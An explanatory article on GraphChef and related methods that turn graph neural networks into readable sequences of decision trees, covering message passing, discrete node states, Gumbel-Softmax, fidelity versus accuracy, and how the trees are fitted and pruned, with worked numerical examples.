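# Decision-tree recipes as explanations of graph neural networks: how they are built and what they can and cannot capture

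## Graph neural networks, decision trees and what it means to explain one with the other

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph of atoms connected by bonds, and a discussion thread as a graph of users connected by replies. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and predicts something about it, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. It passes vectors of numbers along the edges, and after a few rounds the numbers have no obvious meaning to a person. One way to explain such a network is to replace its numerical parts with small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests on facts such as how many of a node's neighbours are of a certain kind. The full sequence of trees is called a recipe, and it classifies every graph or node in a dataset.

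The term "recipe" comes from *GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024). Its opening example uses PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 proteins, and the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins. Each protein is a graph whose nodes are helices, sheets and turns, the local shapes into which a chain of amino acids folds. (The paper's appendix describes the nodes as single amino acids instead, but either way each node has one of three types.) As Müller and colleagues read their recipe, a protein counts as an enzyme if it has at most 8 helices and turns combined, or at most 3 sheets. Their example protein has 9 helices and turns, too many for the first test, but it passes the second with 2 sheets, so the recipe classes it as an enzyme.

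Most explainers for GNNs would instead produce a picture of this one protein with its two sheets highlighted. The picture would show that the sheets matter, but not whether they have to touch each other or whether there must be exactly two. The recipe's rule uses no edges, so the sheets don't have to touch, and it allows any number of sheets up to three. The rule also covers the other 1,112 proteins. Under this rule, extra sheets can only count against being an enzyme, which the picture hardly suggests. A protein is put in the other class only if it has at least 9 non-sheets and at least 4 sheets, so every protein with 12 nodes or fewer is classified as an enzyme.

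PROTEINS is an easy case. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, cites the known observation that simple counting can beat ordinary GNNs on this dataset. On harder datasets a model needs the edges, so it matters how a GNN uses them.

### Message passing

Each node in these graphs also has features, a row of numbers such as a code for the type of atom. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, write the graph as $G = (V, E, X)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the set of edges and $X$ the matrix whose rows are the nodes' features. In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node, such as the subfield of each paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it predicts one label for the entire graph, as with the proteins.

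Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, noticed that at least eight existing models for graphs were variants of one procedure, and named it message passing. Every node keeps a vector. In each round, or layer, it collects messages from its neighbours, combines them, and updates its own vector. For graphs without edge features the general update is

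$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its row of features. After $k$ layers the vector depends on everything within $k$ steps of the node. To classify a node, the network applies a final function to that node's vector. To classify a graph, it first pools the vectors of all nodes, usually by adding them up, because the result must not depend on the order in which someone happened to list the nodes.

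The standard choice for the two functions, and the usual black-box baseline in work on recipes, is the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that the designer fixes or the network learns. The sum matters because the mean and maximum can miss differences in the number of neighbours. If one atom has two carbon neighbours and another has four, the mean of the neighbours' vectors is the same for both atoms, and so is the maximum, but the sum differs. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, reports that no later alternative has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

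*Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) includes a four-node graph that is small enough to update by hand. Its nodes are a, b, c and d, and its edges are a–b, a–c, b–c and b–d, so a, b and c form a triangle and d is connected only to b. Each node may have attribute p, attribute q, both or neither, so its feature vector has two entries, each 0 or 1.

| Node | Own vector (p, q) | Neighbours | Sum over neighbours | Total with ε = 0 | Total with ε = 0.5 |
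|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1) | b, c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| b | (1, 0) | a, c, d | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| c | (0, 0) | a, b | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| d | (1, 1) | b | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) |

With ε = 0, nodes a and c have the same total, although a has attribute q and c has no attributes. The total doesn't separate a node's own attributes from those of its neighbours. With ε = 0.5 the two totals differ, which is why the formula includes ε.

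The column of neighbour sums can be read as counts. Node b, for example, has one neighbour with p and two with q. But the perceptron then turns each total into a new vector, which has 16 real numbers in the GIN baseline that Müller and colleagues trained for *DT+GNN*. The next layer adds up these vectors, and the results are no longer counts. GraphChef makes the sums counts again by allowing each node only one of a few discrete states.

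### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree sorts examples into groups by yes-or-no tests and gives one label to each final group, called a leaf. The usual algorithm builds the tree from the top. It tries every feature, and every threshold for numerical features, and keeps the test that makes the two resulting groups most uniform in their labels. It then repeats the search within each group until the group is uniform enough or the tree reaches a size limit.

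Take the same four nodes, forget the edges, and suppose that the values to predict are 0.2 for a, 0.8 for b, 0.9 for c and 0.1 for d. These are the numbers that Pluska and colleagues use. A test on p yields the groups {b, d} and {a, c}, each with a variance of 0.1225. A test on q yields {a, d} and {b, c}, each with a variance of 0.0025. So the algorithm picks q. (When the labels are classes, a measure of how mixed the classes are takes the place of the variance.)

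The edges can be brought back as a numerical feature that counts each node's neighbours with q. The count is 0 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c and 0 for d. The test "more than 0" separates {b, c} from {a, d} and does as well as q did. The test "more than 1" isolates b and leaves a, c and d in one group with a variance of about 0.127, which is much worse. The algorithm therefore chooses a threshold of zero, so the test is equivalent to "has at least one neighbour with q". An ordinary tree can use a fact about a graph as long as somebody computes the count first and supplies it as a column.

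Each route through a tree is a conjunction, because an example reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the route. If the tree tests q and then p, node b reaches the leaf "not q, and p". A set of leaves is a disjunction, because an example belongs to the set if it reaches any of those leaves. The leaves of b, c and d together give "(not q and not p) or (not q and p) or (q and p)", which simplifies to "not q, or both q and p".

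The PROTEINS rule has this form. Suppose a tree first tests whether a protein has at most 8 non-sheets and, if it doesn't, whether it has at most 3 sheets. Passing either test leads to an enzyme leaf. The paths to these two leaves give the rule "at most 8 non-sheets, or more than 8 non-sheets and at most 3 sheets". The condition "more than 8 non-sheets" is redundant, and dropping it gives the rule as Müller and colleagues state it.

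### Trees from trained networks

Training a simpler model to reproduce the outputs of a trained network is called distillation, and people were distilling networks into trees long before anyone did so with graph neural networks. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm for tabular data, where every example is a row with the same columns. TREPAN treats the network as a black box. It replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions and grows a tree to predict those.

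Fewer examples reach the tests further down a tree, so an ordinary algorithm has to choose those tests from little data. TREPAN instead generates new rows that satisfy all the tests so far and has the network classify them, so that it chooses each test using at least 1,000 rows. It always expands the leaf with the most room for improvement, measured as the share of examples that reach the leaf times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. Its tests can require that at least m of n conditions hold, and trees for graphs use similar thresholds on counts.

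On a heart-disease dataset, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a tree grown directly from the data with the standard C4.5 algorithm 71.0%. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than the directly grown ones on the other three datasets, although the difference on one was not statistically significant. So growing a tree to imitate a network can make it more accurate than growing it directly from the data, at least where the network was the better classifier.

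Müller and colleagues list several more extraction methods from the following decade, followed by a shift towards changing the network itself. In 2017 Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a penalty on weights that a tree could not easily imitate. In 2019 Schaaf and colleagues got smaller and more accurate trees by encouraging sparse weights. Aytekin showed in 2022 that any neural network can be turned into an exactly equivalent decision tree, but the number of leaves may grow exponentially, which would make the tree too large to be useful to a reader.

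A fixed set of table columns cannot fully describe a node in a graph, because a node can have any number of neighbours, in no particular order, and its class may depend on information one or more hops away. Using several trees in sequence solves this, because each tree can count the results of the one before. In an example that Pluska and colleagues work through on a four-node graph, a node qualifies if it has more than one neighbour that does not have exactly one q-neighbour. This rule can be applied in two steps. The first marks every node that does not have exactly one q-neighbour, which gives a, b and d. The second counts each node's marked neighbours: a has 1, b has 2, c has 2 and d has 1, so b and c qualify. Each step uses only immediate neighbours, but the result depends on nodes two edges away, as with two layers of message passing.

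### Replacement, stand-in or description

"Explaining a network with a tree" can mean different things, and evidence that a tree explains a network in one sense may be irrelevant to whether it does in another.

The tree may replace the network. GraphChef is a model of this type, which its authors call self-explainable. Once the trees are in place, they make the predictions, so there is no separate hidden process that the recipe could get wrong. A user then needs to know whether the trees predict well and are small enough to read.

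TREPAN's trees are stand-ins for a network that remains in use, and people consult them to find out what the network does. A tree whose predictions often differ from the network's is a bad stand-in, even if it is accurate and its rules look sensible.

A tree may also serve as a description of the data. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, distinguishes two reasons for learning a model from examples: to perform a task and to gain insight into the data. The second reason can make a tree worth having even if nobody deploys it. Pluska and colleagues say explicitly that this is closer to their aim. They want an interpretable classifier for the data and use the trained GNN as guidance, so it is an advantage if their tree differs from the network and is right.

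The same recipe can succeed in one of these roles and fail in another. As a replacement, the PROTEINS recipe fully explains its own classifications, but it gives no information about a GIN trained separately on the same proteins, which may classify them by other criteria. As a description, it holds for this dataset, but whether it holds for enzymes in general depends on how the dataset was assembled.

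### Accuracy and fidelity

Two measures keep these roles apart, and Craven and Shavlik defined both. Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the tree gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong. Here are ten invented proteins, with E for enzyme and N for not an enzyme:

| Protein | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
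| True label | E | E | E | E | E | N | N | N | N | N |
| Network | E | E | E | E | N | N | N | N | N | E |
| Tree A | N | E | E | E | E | E | N | N | N | N |
| Tree B | E | E | E | E | N | N | N | N | N | E |

The network and both trees are each right on 8 out of 10 proteins. Tree A is wrong on proteins 1 and 6, where the network is right, and right on proteins 5 and 10, where the network is wrong, so the two agree on 6 out of 10. Tree B makes the same mistakes as the network and agrees with it on all 10. With two classes and two models that are each 80% accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, so matching the network's accuracy does not establish that a tree has high fidelity.

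This happens with real data too. One of Craven and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%, but fidelity was 85.7%, so the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network was right and the tree wrong on roughly 9% of the cases, and the tree was right and the network wrong on roughly 6%.

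Fidelity measures only whether the recipe and the network make the same predictions, so even perfect fidelity doesn't show that they reach them in the same way. If every test protein with more than 3 sheets also had more than 8 other nodes, a network that used only the number of sheets would agree with the PROTEINS recipe on the whole test set. The two would disagree on a new protein with 4 sheets and 8 or fewer other nodes.

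## Giving each node one of a few discrete states

A decision tree can replace a block of a graph neural network only if it can usefully predict the block's output. For a block of the GIN baseline, each leaf would need a vector of 16 decimals, and the next tree would have to test sums of such vectors, which nobody could read. Müller and colleagues therefore train a different network from the start, in which every node is in one of at most ten states after each layer, so each tree has a short list of classes to predict. They call it the dish network, for "differentiable stone-h", a play on the stone-age model of distributed computing. Iterated decision trees, a later method, start from an ordinary trained network instead.

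### The stone-age model

Distributed computing studies what a network of devices can work out when each device communicates only with its neighbours. The standard model treats the devices as full computers that send large messages. Emek, Smula and Wattenhofer (2012), in *Stone Age Distributed Computing*, wanted a model for much weaker devices, such as living cells or nanoscale machines. (Emek and Wattenhofer published the conference version in 2013.) Each node in their model is a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A node sends the same letter, from a small alphabet, to all its neighbours, and stores the last letter that arrived from each of them. Its next state depends on its current state and on how many of the stored letters are of a certain kind. The node can count these only up to a fixed number $b$:

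$$f_b(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x < b \\ \text{"}b\text{ or more"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $b = 3$, a node can distinguish between none, one, two, and three or more. The number of states, the alphabet and $b$ do not depend on the size of the network or on how many neighbours a node has.

Such machines can still solve some classic problems, such as selecting a set of nodes in which no two are adjacent and to which no other node can be added. Emek and colleagues do this with seven states and rules that test only whether a node has any neighbours in a given state. The running time grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of nodes. Another of their protocols colours any tree-shaped network with three colours so that neighbours always differ, using $b = 3$. But they show that these machines cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve in constant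 time. The model still features in theoretical work such as *Self-Stabilizing Algorithms in the Uniform Port Model* (2026).

The dish network keeps the stone-age model's small set of states but drops its limit on counting. In *DT+GNN*, Müller and colleagues say that unlimited counts gave better results and did not make the model harder to interpret. The 2024 paper calls the dish network the GNN equivalent of the stone-age model, although that paper's formula also leaves counts unlimited.

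The difference matters less once trees have replaced the neural parts. If the largest threshold in a tree is "more than 45 neighbours in this state", the tree cannot distinguish 46 such neighbours from 460, and a stone-age node with $b = 46$ could apply the same test. However, GraphChef's trees can also test whether a node has more neighbours in one state than in another. No fixed $b$ is enough for every such comparison, because distinguishing 1,001 neighbours in one state from 1,000 in another requires $b$ to be at least 1,001, and larger counts require a larger $b$.

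The dish network also updates all nodes together for a fixed number of layers, each with its own rules, whereas stone-age nodes run at their own pace, may choose their next state at random, and apply the same rules for as long as the task takes.

### The dish layer

The dish layer is a GIN layer with a function called Gumbel-Softmax applied to its output:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{Gumbel}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

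In this form, the perceptron receives the node's own state and the sum of its neighbours' states as separate inputs, so it doesn't need GIN's ε to distinguish them.

A one-hot vector represents each state: it has one entry per state, with a 1 for the state that the node is in and 0 everywhere else. Take three states and a node with four neighbours, one in state 0, two in state 1 and one in state 2. The sum is

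$$(1,0,0) + (0,1,0) + (0,1,0) + (0,0,1) = (1,2,1),$$

which is the number of neighbours in each state. After the update the node again has exactly one state, so the sums in the next layer are counts as well.

The obvious way to get a single state would be to pick the largest of the perceptron's outputs. But gradient descent relies on how the output changes when the weights change slightly. A hard choice usually doesn't change at all, and occasionally it jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the network can't learn from it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the hard choice with a smooth approximation:

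$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability the network gives state $i$, and $g_i$ is random noise, computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking the state with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$ would select state $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$. The formula instead gives every state a share, with the shares adding up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the largest share comes to 1.

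Suppose that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and that the noise happens to be 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The shares are then:

| Temperature τ | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

State 1 gets the largest value in this draw because of its noise, although state 0 gets the largest value in half of all draws in the long run. At a temperature of 0.1 the vector is almost one-hot. But at a low temperature the gradients vary a lot from draw to draw, which makes training less stable. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but on one of their tasks a constant temperature of 1 was good enough.

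A vector like (0.37, 0.54, 0.09) mixes several states, so adding up such vectors doesn't give counts. Jang and colleagues also describe a "straight-through" version, which passes on the exact one-hot vector but computes gradients as if it had passed on the soft one. The sums are then true counts even during training, but the gradients are approximate. Müller and colleagues don't include the temperature or the version in their list of training settings. With either version, the trees need one-hot states because they learn to predict each node's state.

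### Encoder and decoder

Before the first dish layer, an encoder made of a perceptron followed by Gumbel-Softmax turns each node's features into a state. If a dataset has no node features, the encoder puts all nodes in the same state, so the first dish layer can only count each node's neighbours. If there are many features, the encoder has to discard a lot of information. In Cora, a citation network, it has to reduce the 1,433 features that record the words in each paper to one of ten states. For OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network with 40 classes, Müller and colleagues raised the number of states to 50 and the width of GIN to 128.

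The decoder makes the final prediction. For node classification, it receives the node's state after the encoder and after every layer, through skip connections that bypass the later layers. With five layers, it receives six one-hot vectors of ten entries each. Without skip connections, later states would have to preserve any earlier fact the decoder needs, which would use up some of the ten states.

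To classify whole graphs, the network sums the one-hot vectors of all nodes at each layer and passes the totals to the decoder. Like the sums over neighbours, these totals count how many nodes are in each state. For PROTEINS, the encoder can put sheets in one state and helices and turns in another. The totals after the encoder are then the two numbers that the recipe tests, so the decoder can ignore all later layers.

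### How much a state can hold

Müller and colleagues argue that, in principle, using discrete states does not reduce expressive power. If a GIN's vectors hold $\log_2 d$ bits, they can take at most $d$ different values, so a dish network with $d$ states could give each value its own state. For a graph with $n$ nodes, *DT+GNN* matches messages of $O(\log n)$ bits with $O(n)$ states. But $O(n)$ states can be too few, because $c \log_2 n$ bits can take $n^c$ values. With 1,000 nodes and $c = 2$, messages of about 20 bits would need a million states.

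The principle is sound, but it explains little about the trained networks. Ten states carry $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, while GIN's 16 numbers carry 512 bits at the usual 32 bits each. To match every possible vector, a dish network would need $2^{512}$ states, a number with 155 digits.

A fairer comparison uses a single dataset, PROTEINS, which has 1,113 graphs with 39 nodes on average, or about 43,500 nodes in total. On this dataset, a GIN can't produce more distinct vectors than that in any layer, so about 15.4 bits would be enough to give each vector its own state. This is still far more than 3.3 bits, and a recipe with 43,500 states would be useless as an explanation.

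The layer loses information when it chooses a node's new state. With ten states, a node with four neighbours can have 715 combinations of neighbour states, or 7,150 if its own state is included. The layer has to map all of these to ten new states. For example, suppose a node's class depends on the total number of neighbours that its own neighbours have. Two GIN layers can compute this total. In a dish network, each neighbour can pass on its count only as one of ten states, so if the counts range from 1 to 50, some must share a state and the exact total is lost.

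In return, every quantity a tree might test is either a state or a whole number. A reader can describe a state in words, such as "has at least three neighbours", and use that description to understand the next tree. The trade seems worthwhile on many benchmarks, where the dish network is about as accurate as GIN, but the argument about bits doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other tasks.

### Finding the layers and states that matter

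Müller and colleagues start with five layers and ten states on their main benchmarks, and compare this network with a five-layer GIN of width 16. Both networks use a two-layer perceptron for each update. They train for up to 1,500 passes over the training data, stopping early if the error on validation data stops falling. Training on PROTEINS takes about five minutes on a laptop.

They then convert the network into trees and look at which layers and states the trees actually use. If the recipe leaves some out, they train a new network without them. They report in *DT+GNN* that this doesn't improve accuracy but makes the model smaller and easier to interpret. GIN keeps its full size. The 2024 paper gives these numbers:

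| Dataset | What the model predicts | Layers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | A node's distance from an infected node | 5 | 6 |
| Negative Evidence | Whether a node has more red or blue neighbours | 1 | 3 |
| BA-Shapes | A node's position in a house-shaped pattern, if any | 5 | 5 |
| Tree-Cycles | Whether a node is in a cycle or a tree | 5 | 5 |
| Tree-Grid | Whether a node is in a grid or a tree | 5 | 5 |
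| BA-2Motifs | Whether a graph contains a house or a cycle | 4 | 6 |
| MUTAG | Whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria | 4 | 6 |
| Mutagenicity | Whether a drug compound causes mutations | 3 | 8 |
| BBBP | Whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier | 3 | 5 |
| PROTEINS | Whether a protein is an enzyme | 3 | 5 |
| IMDB-BINARY | Whether an actor's genre is action or romance | 3 | 5 |
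| REDDIT-BINARY | Whether a thread is questions and answers or discussion | 2 | 5 |
| COLLAB | A researcher's field of physics | 3 | 8 |

No dataset needs all ten states. Some of the numbers of states and layers in the table are easy to explain. Negative Evidence, for example, has nodes of three colours and can be solved with one round of counting. But the numbers aren't minimums. The table lists three layers for PROTEINS, although the published recipe uses no edges at all, and the Tree-Cycles recipe reaches its answer after three of its five layers. Each published recipe shows a single trained model, so models trained on other splits of the data may have used more layers.

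### From DT+GNN to later discrete networks

Most of this design was already in *DT+GNN* in 2022, where the dish layer was called Diff-DT+GNN. A 2023 workshop paper by Müller and colleagues, *GraphChef: Learning the Recipe of Your Dataset*, introduced the new name and emphasized explaining a whole dataset. The full GraphChef paper followed in 2024. It reports the same accuracies as the 2022 paper for GIN, the dish network and the trees on the 13 datasets above, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The 2024 paper adds plain decision trees as a baseline and results for citation networks with many features. In the table of layers and states, only REDDIT-BINARY changed, from three layers to two.

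*GraphFSA* (Grötschla, Mathys and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the stone-age model than GraphChef does. It learns one finite state machine that every node runs at every step, and it keeps the model's limit on counting. In one example, the machine determines whether each node is an even or odd distance from a root. A node waits until a neighbour has an answer and then takes the opposite one. Because the rules are the same at every step, the machine can run for more steps on larger graphs. However, its rules form a table with a separate entry for each combination of counts. With ten states and counts of "none, one, two or more", there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations for each current state. A decision tree avoids such a table because each leaf can cover thousands of combinations.

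Other recent methods get discrete states without training a neural network first. *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the leaf a node reaches in a decision tree as the node's state and combines it with a code for the shape of the node's surroundings. A second tree classifies the graph using counts of these combinations. The number of leaves is chosen by evolutionary search, and the paper reports training 10 to 100 times faster than existing self-explainable GNNs. In *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025), nodes exchange messages about which logical clauses they match, and one can trace a clause in a later layer back to the original features.

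*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) applies the idea to a network that learns a sorting algorithm. After every step, four small output layers each predict one bit per node, and together the bits place the node in one of six states. The designers defined these states beforehand as roles in the algorithm. Nobody defines the dish network's states in advance, so a reader has to work out what each one means from the tree that assigns it.

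## Fitting the trees: features, thresholds and pruning

A trained dish network still uses perceptrons to assign states, so a person can see a node's state but not the rule that assigned it. Müller and colleagues replace each perceptron with a decision tree and then prune the trees until they are small enough to read. On PROTEINS, pruning reduces the average total number of tests across the trees from 206 to 9.

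### One tree per block

Müller and colleagues first run all the training graphs through the trained network and record the inputs and outputs of every block. In a dish layer, each node supplies one row of data, with its state and neighbour counts as the inputs and its next state as the output. They then train a tree to predict the output from the inputs, which is an ordinary classification problem. The encoder and decoder each get a tree in the same way, so a three-layer network becomes five trees and a five-layer network becomes seven. On PROTEINS this takes a few seconds.

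This stage uses no true labels. Each layer's tree learns the network's states, which have no true labels, and the decoder's tree learns the class that the network predicts, even when that prediction is wrong.

The trees don't all have the same amount of training data. On PROTEINS, the trees for the encoder and the layers can learn from tens of thousands of rows. But in graph classification, the decoder's tree has only one row per graph, which is about a thousand rows on PROTEINS and fewer than 188 on MUTAG. TREPAN made up for such shortages by generating new rows and having the network classify them. GraphChef uses only the training graphs, although one could run extra graphs through the network in the same way.

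A single tree fitted to the whole network, from the input graph to the final class, would have to repeat the same local rule for every node and every round. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, prove that this can make the tree very large. Their example is whether a path of at most two edges connects two given nodes. A simple tree that every node applies for a fixed number of rounds can answer this, but the size of an ordinary decision tree for the same question grows faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes. They also give an algorithm that provably distils a suitable network into message passing with a small tree as the local rule. However, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the graph, and they claim efficiency only for a fixed graph size, a constant number of rounds and shallow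 trees. GraphChef has no such guarantee, so only experiments can show how well its trees fit.

### States, counts and comparisons

A tree for a dish layer can test three things about a node $v$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{state:}\quad & s_i(v) = 1 \text{ if } v \text{ is in state } i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise} \\
\text{count:}\quad & c_i(v) = \text{the number of neighbours of } v \text{ in state } i \\
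\text{comparison:}\quad & \Delta_{ij}(v) = 1 \text{ if } c_i(v) > c_j(v), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}
\end{aligned}
$$

State and comparison features are already yes-or-no facts. A count feature needs a threshold, so its test has the form "more than $y$ neighbours in state $i$", where the tree-growing algorithm chooses $y$.

| Feature | Number with $d$ states | With 10 states |
|---|---|---|
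| State | $d$ | 10 |
| Count | $d$ | 10 |
| Comparison | $d(d-1)$ | 90 |
| Total | $d(d+1)$ | 110 |

There are 90 comparisons rather than 45 because order matters. If a node doesn't have more neighbours in state 1 than in state 2, it may have fewer or equally many. The reverse comparison distinguishes these two cases.

With three states, each node has 12 features. If the node from the previous section, whose neighbour counts are 1, 2 and 1, is in state 0, its state features are 1, 0 and 0. Of the six comparisons, only "more in state 1 than in state 0" and "more in state 1 than in state 2" are true.

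The number of features grows with the square of the number of states, so retraining with fewer states removes many features. Six states give 42 features and five give 30. The 50 states that Müller and colleagues used for the citation network OGBN-Arxiv give 2,550.

The first tree, in the encoder, tests a node's original features, such as whether it is a sheet. The last tree, in the decoder, tests the states or totals it receives from the encoder and every layer, and can also compare totals. With four layers and six states, as on MUTAG, there are 30 totals, plus another 150 features if the tree compares the totals within each block. With 180 features and fewer than 188 rows, a test can easily work by chance, which is one reason to prune the tree afterwards.

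### Why comparisons come ready-made

A tree that has only the counts must test them one at a time. Suppose that a node's next state depends on whether it has more neighbours in state A than in state B, and that both counts run from 0 to 3. The right answers are:

| | 0 in B | 1 in B | 2 in B | 3 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 in A** | no | no | no | no |
| **1 in A** | yes | no | no | no |
| **2 in A** | yes | yes | no | no |
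| **3 in A** | yes | yes | yes | no |

The border between yes and no runs diagonally, but a threshold on one count can only cut straight across the table or straight down it. The tree therefore has to follow the diagonal like a staircase:

1. More than 0 in A? If not, the answer is no.
2. More than 0 in B? If not, the answer is yes.
3. More than 1 in A? If not, the answer is no.
4. More than 1 in B? If not, the answer is yes.
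5. More than 2 in A? If not, the answer is no.
6. More than 2 in B? If not, the answer is yes, and otherwise it is no.

Six tests are the minimum. For example, a node with one neighbour in each state and a node with two in A and one in B must be classified differently. Only the test "more than 1 in A" can separate them, because they differ only in A, and similar pairs require each of the other five tests. A smaller tree can only approximate the correct answers. The rule "more than 1 in A and at most 1 in B" uses two tests and is right for 14 of the 16 combinations.

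In general, counts from 0 to $m$ require $2m$ tests. The staircase also fails as soon as the counts go beyond its last step. A node with five neighbours in A and four in B passes all six tests above and gets the answer no, although it has more in A. With the comparison feature, a single test is right for counts of any size. (Only "more than" gets this treatment, so a tree would again need a staircase for "twice as many".)

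The Negative Evidence dataset requires this comparison. Its graph has ten red nodes, ten blue nodes and 1,980 white ones, so a staircase that covered every pair of red and blue counts would need 20 tests. GraphChef's recipe has 5 tests after pruning, including those that distinguish the colours. Müller and colleagues say that comparison features helped in their experiments, but they report no accuracies or tree sizes for trees built without them, so the size of the benefit on the other datasets is unknown.

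### Choosing thresholds

Müller and colleagues grow the trees with scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. By default, it measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of the group in class $k$. A group with one class has an impurity of 0, and an even mixture of two classes has an impurity of 0.5. Here are ten invented nodes, with their numbers of neighbours in some state and the next state that the network gave them:

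| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Next state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values and averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. These are the best candidates:

| Test | Nodes that fail | Nodes that pass | Average impurity |
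|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | three in state 0 | two in state 0, five in state 1 | 0.29 |
| More than 3 | five in state 0, one in state 1 | four in state 1 | 0.17 |
| More than 4 | five in state 0, two in state 1 | three in state 1 | 0.29 |

The algorithm picks "more than 3", which misclassifies only node 6. It then looks for another feature that separates node 6 from the five nodes in state 0. The difference it finds may be real, or it may be a coincidence that holds only in these data. Many such branches in a large tree apply to only a few nodes.

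Thresholds can look more precise than they are. No node here has exactly 6 neighbours, so "more than 5" and "more than 6" divide the ten nodes in the same way. Scikit-learn sets the threshold at 6, halfway between the observed values of 5 and 7, so a node with 6 neighbours in a new graph would fail the test only because of this convention. In the REDDIT-BINARY recipe, a user with more than 45 neighbours counts as central. The data may support only that threshold, or other thresholds near 45 may divide the users in the same way.

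The fit also gives every row the same weight. REDDIT-BINARY's graphs have 430 nodes on average, and few of these are central users. A tree could put all the central users in the wrong state and still classify almost every node correctly, even though the next tree in the recipe depends on those users' states.

### The size limit

Müller and colleagues give two versions of the limit on each tree's size, 100 nodes in their experimental setup and 100 leaves in their discussion of datasets with many features. A tree of yes-or-no tests has one more leaf than tests, so a limit of 100 leaves allows 99 tests, but a limit of 100 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, allows only 49.

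Judging by the reported sizes, the limit on each tree must be 100 leaves, or very close to it. Before pruning, the Mutagenicity recipe has 375 tests on average. Even a five-layer network has only seven trees, and a limit of 50 leaves would allow 49 tests in each, or 343 in total. Some trees seem to reach the limit. On COLLAB the unpruned recipes have 301 tests with a standard deviation of only 1, and three full trees would account for 297 of them.

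When the number of leaves is limited, scikit-learn always makes the split that reduces impurity most across the whole tree, much as TREPAN expands the leaf with the most room for improvement. The 99 tests are therefore roughly the most useful ones. Müller and colleagues found that the limit alone still left the trees too large, with several hundred tests across five trees for a reader to follow.

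### Errors between trees

Each tree learns from rows that the network produced, but in the finished recipe it gets its inputs from the trees before it. If the first layer's tree puts a node in the wrong state, the second layer's tree receives a row that the network would not have produced for that node.

As an illustration, take a recipe with five trees, as for PROTEINS, and suppose that each tree matches its block on 98% of cases, independently of the others. These aren't measured values. The chance that all five match is

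$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904,$$

or about 90%. Without independence, the share could be as high as 98%, if all five trees fail on the same cases, or as low as 90%, if they never do.

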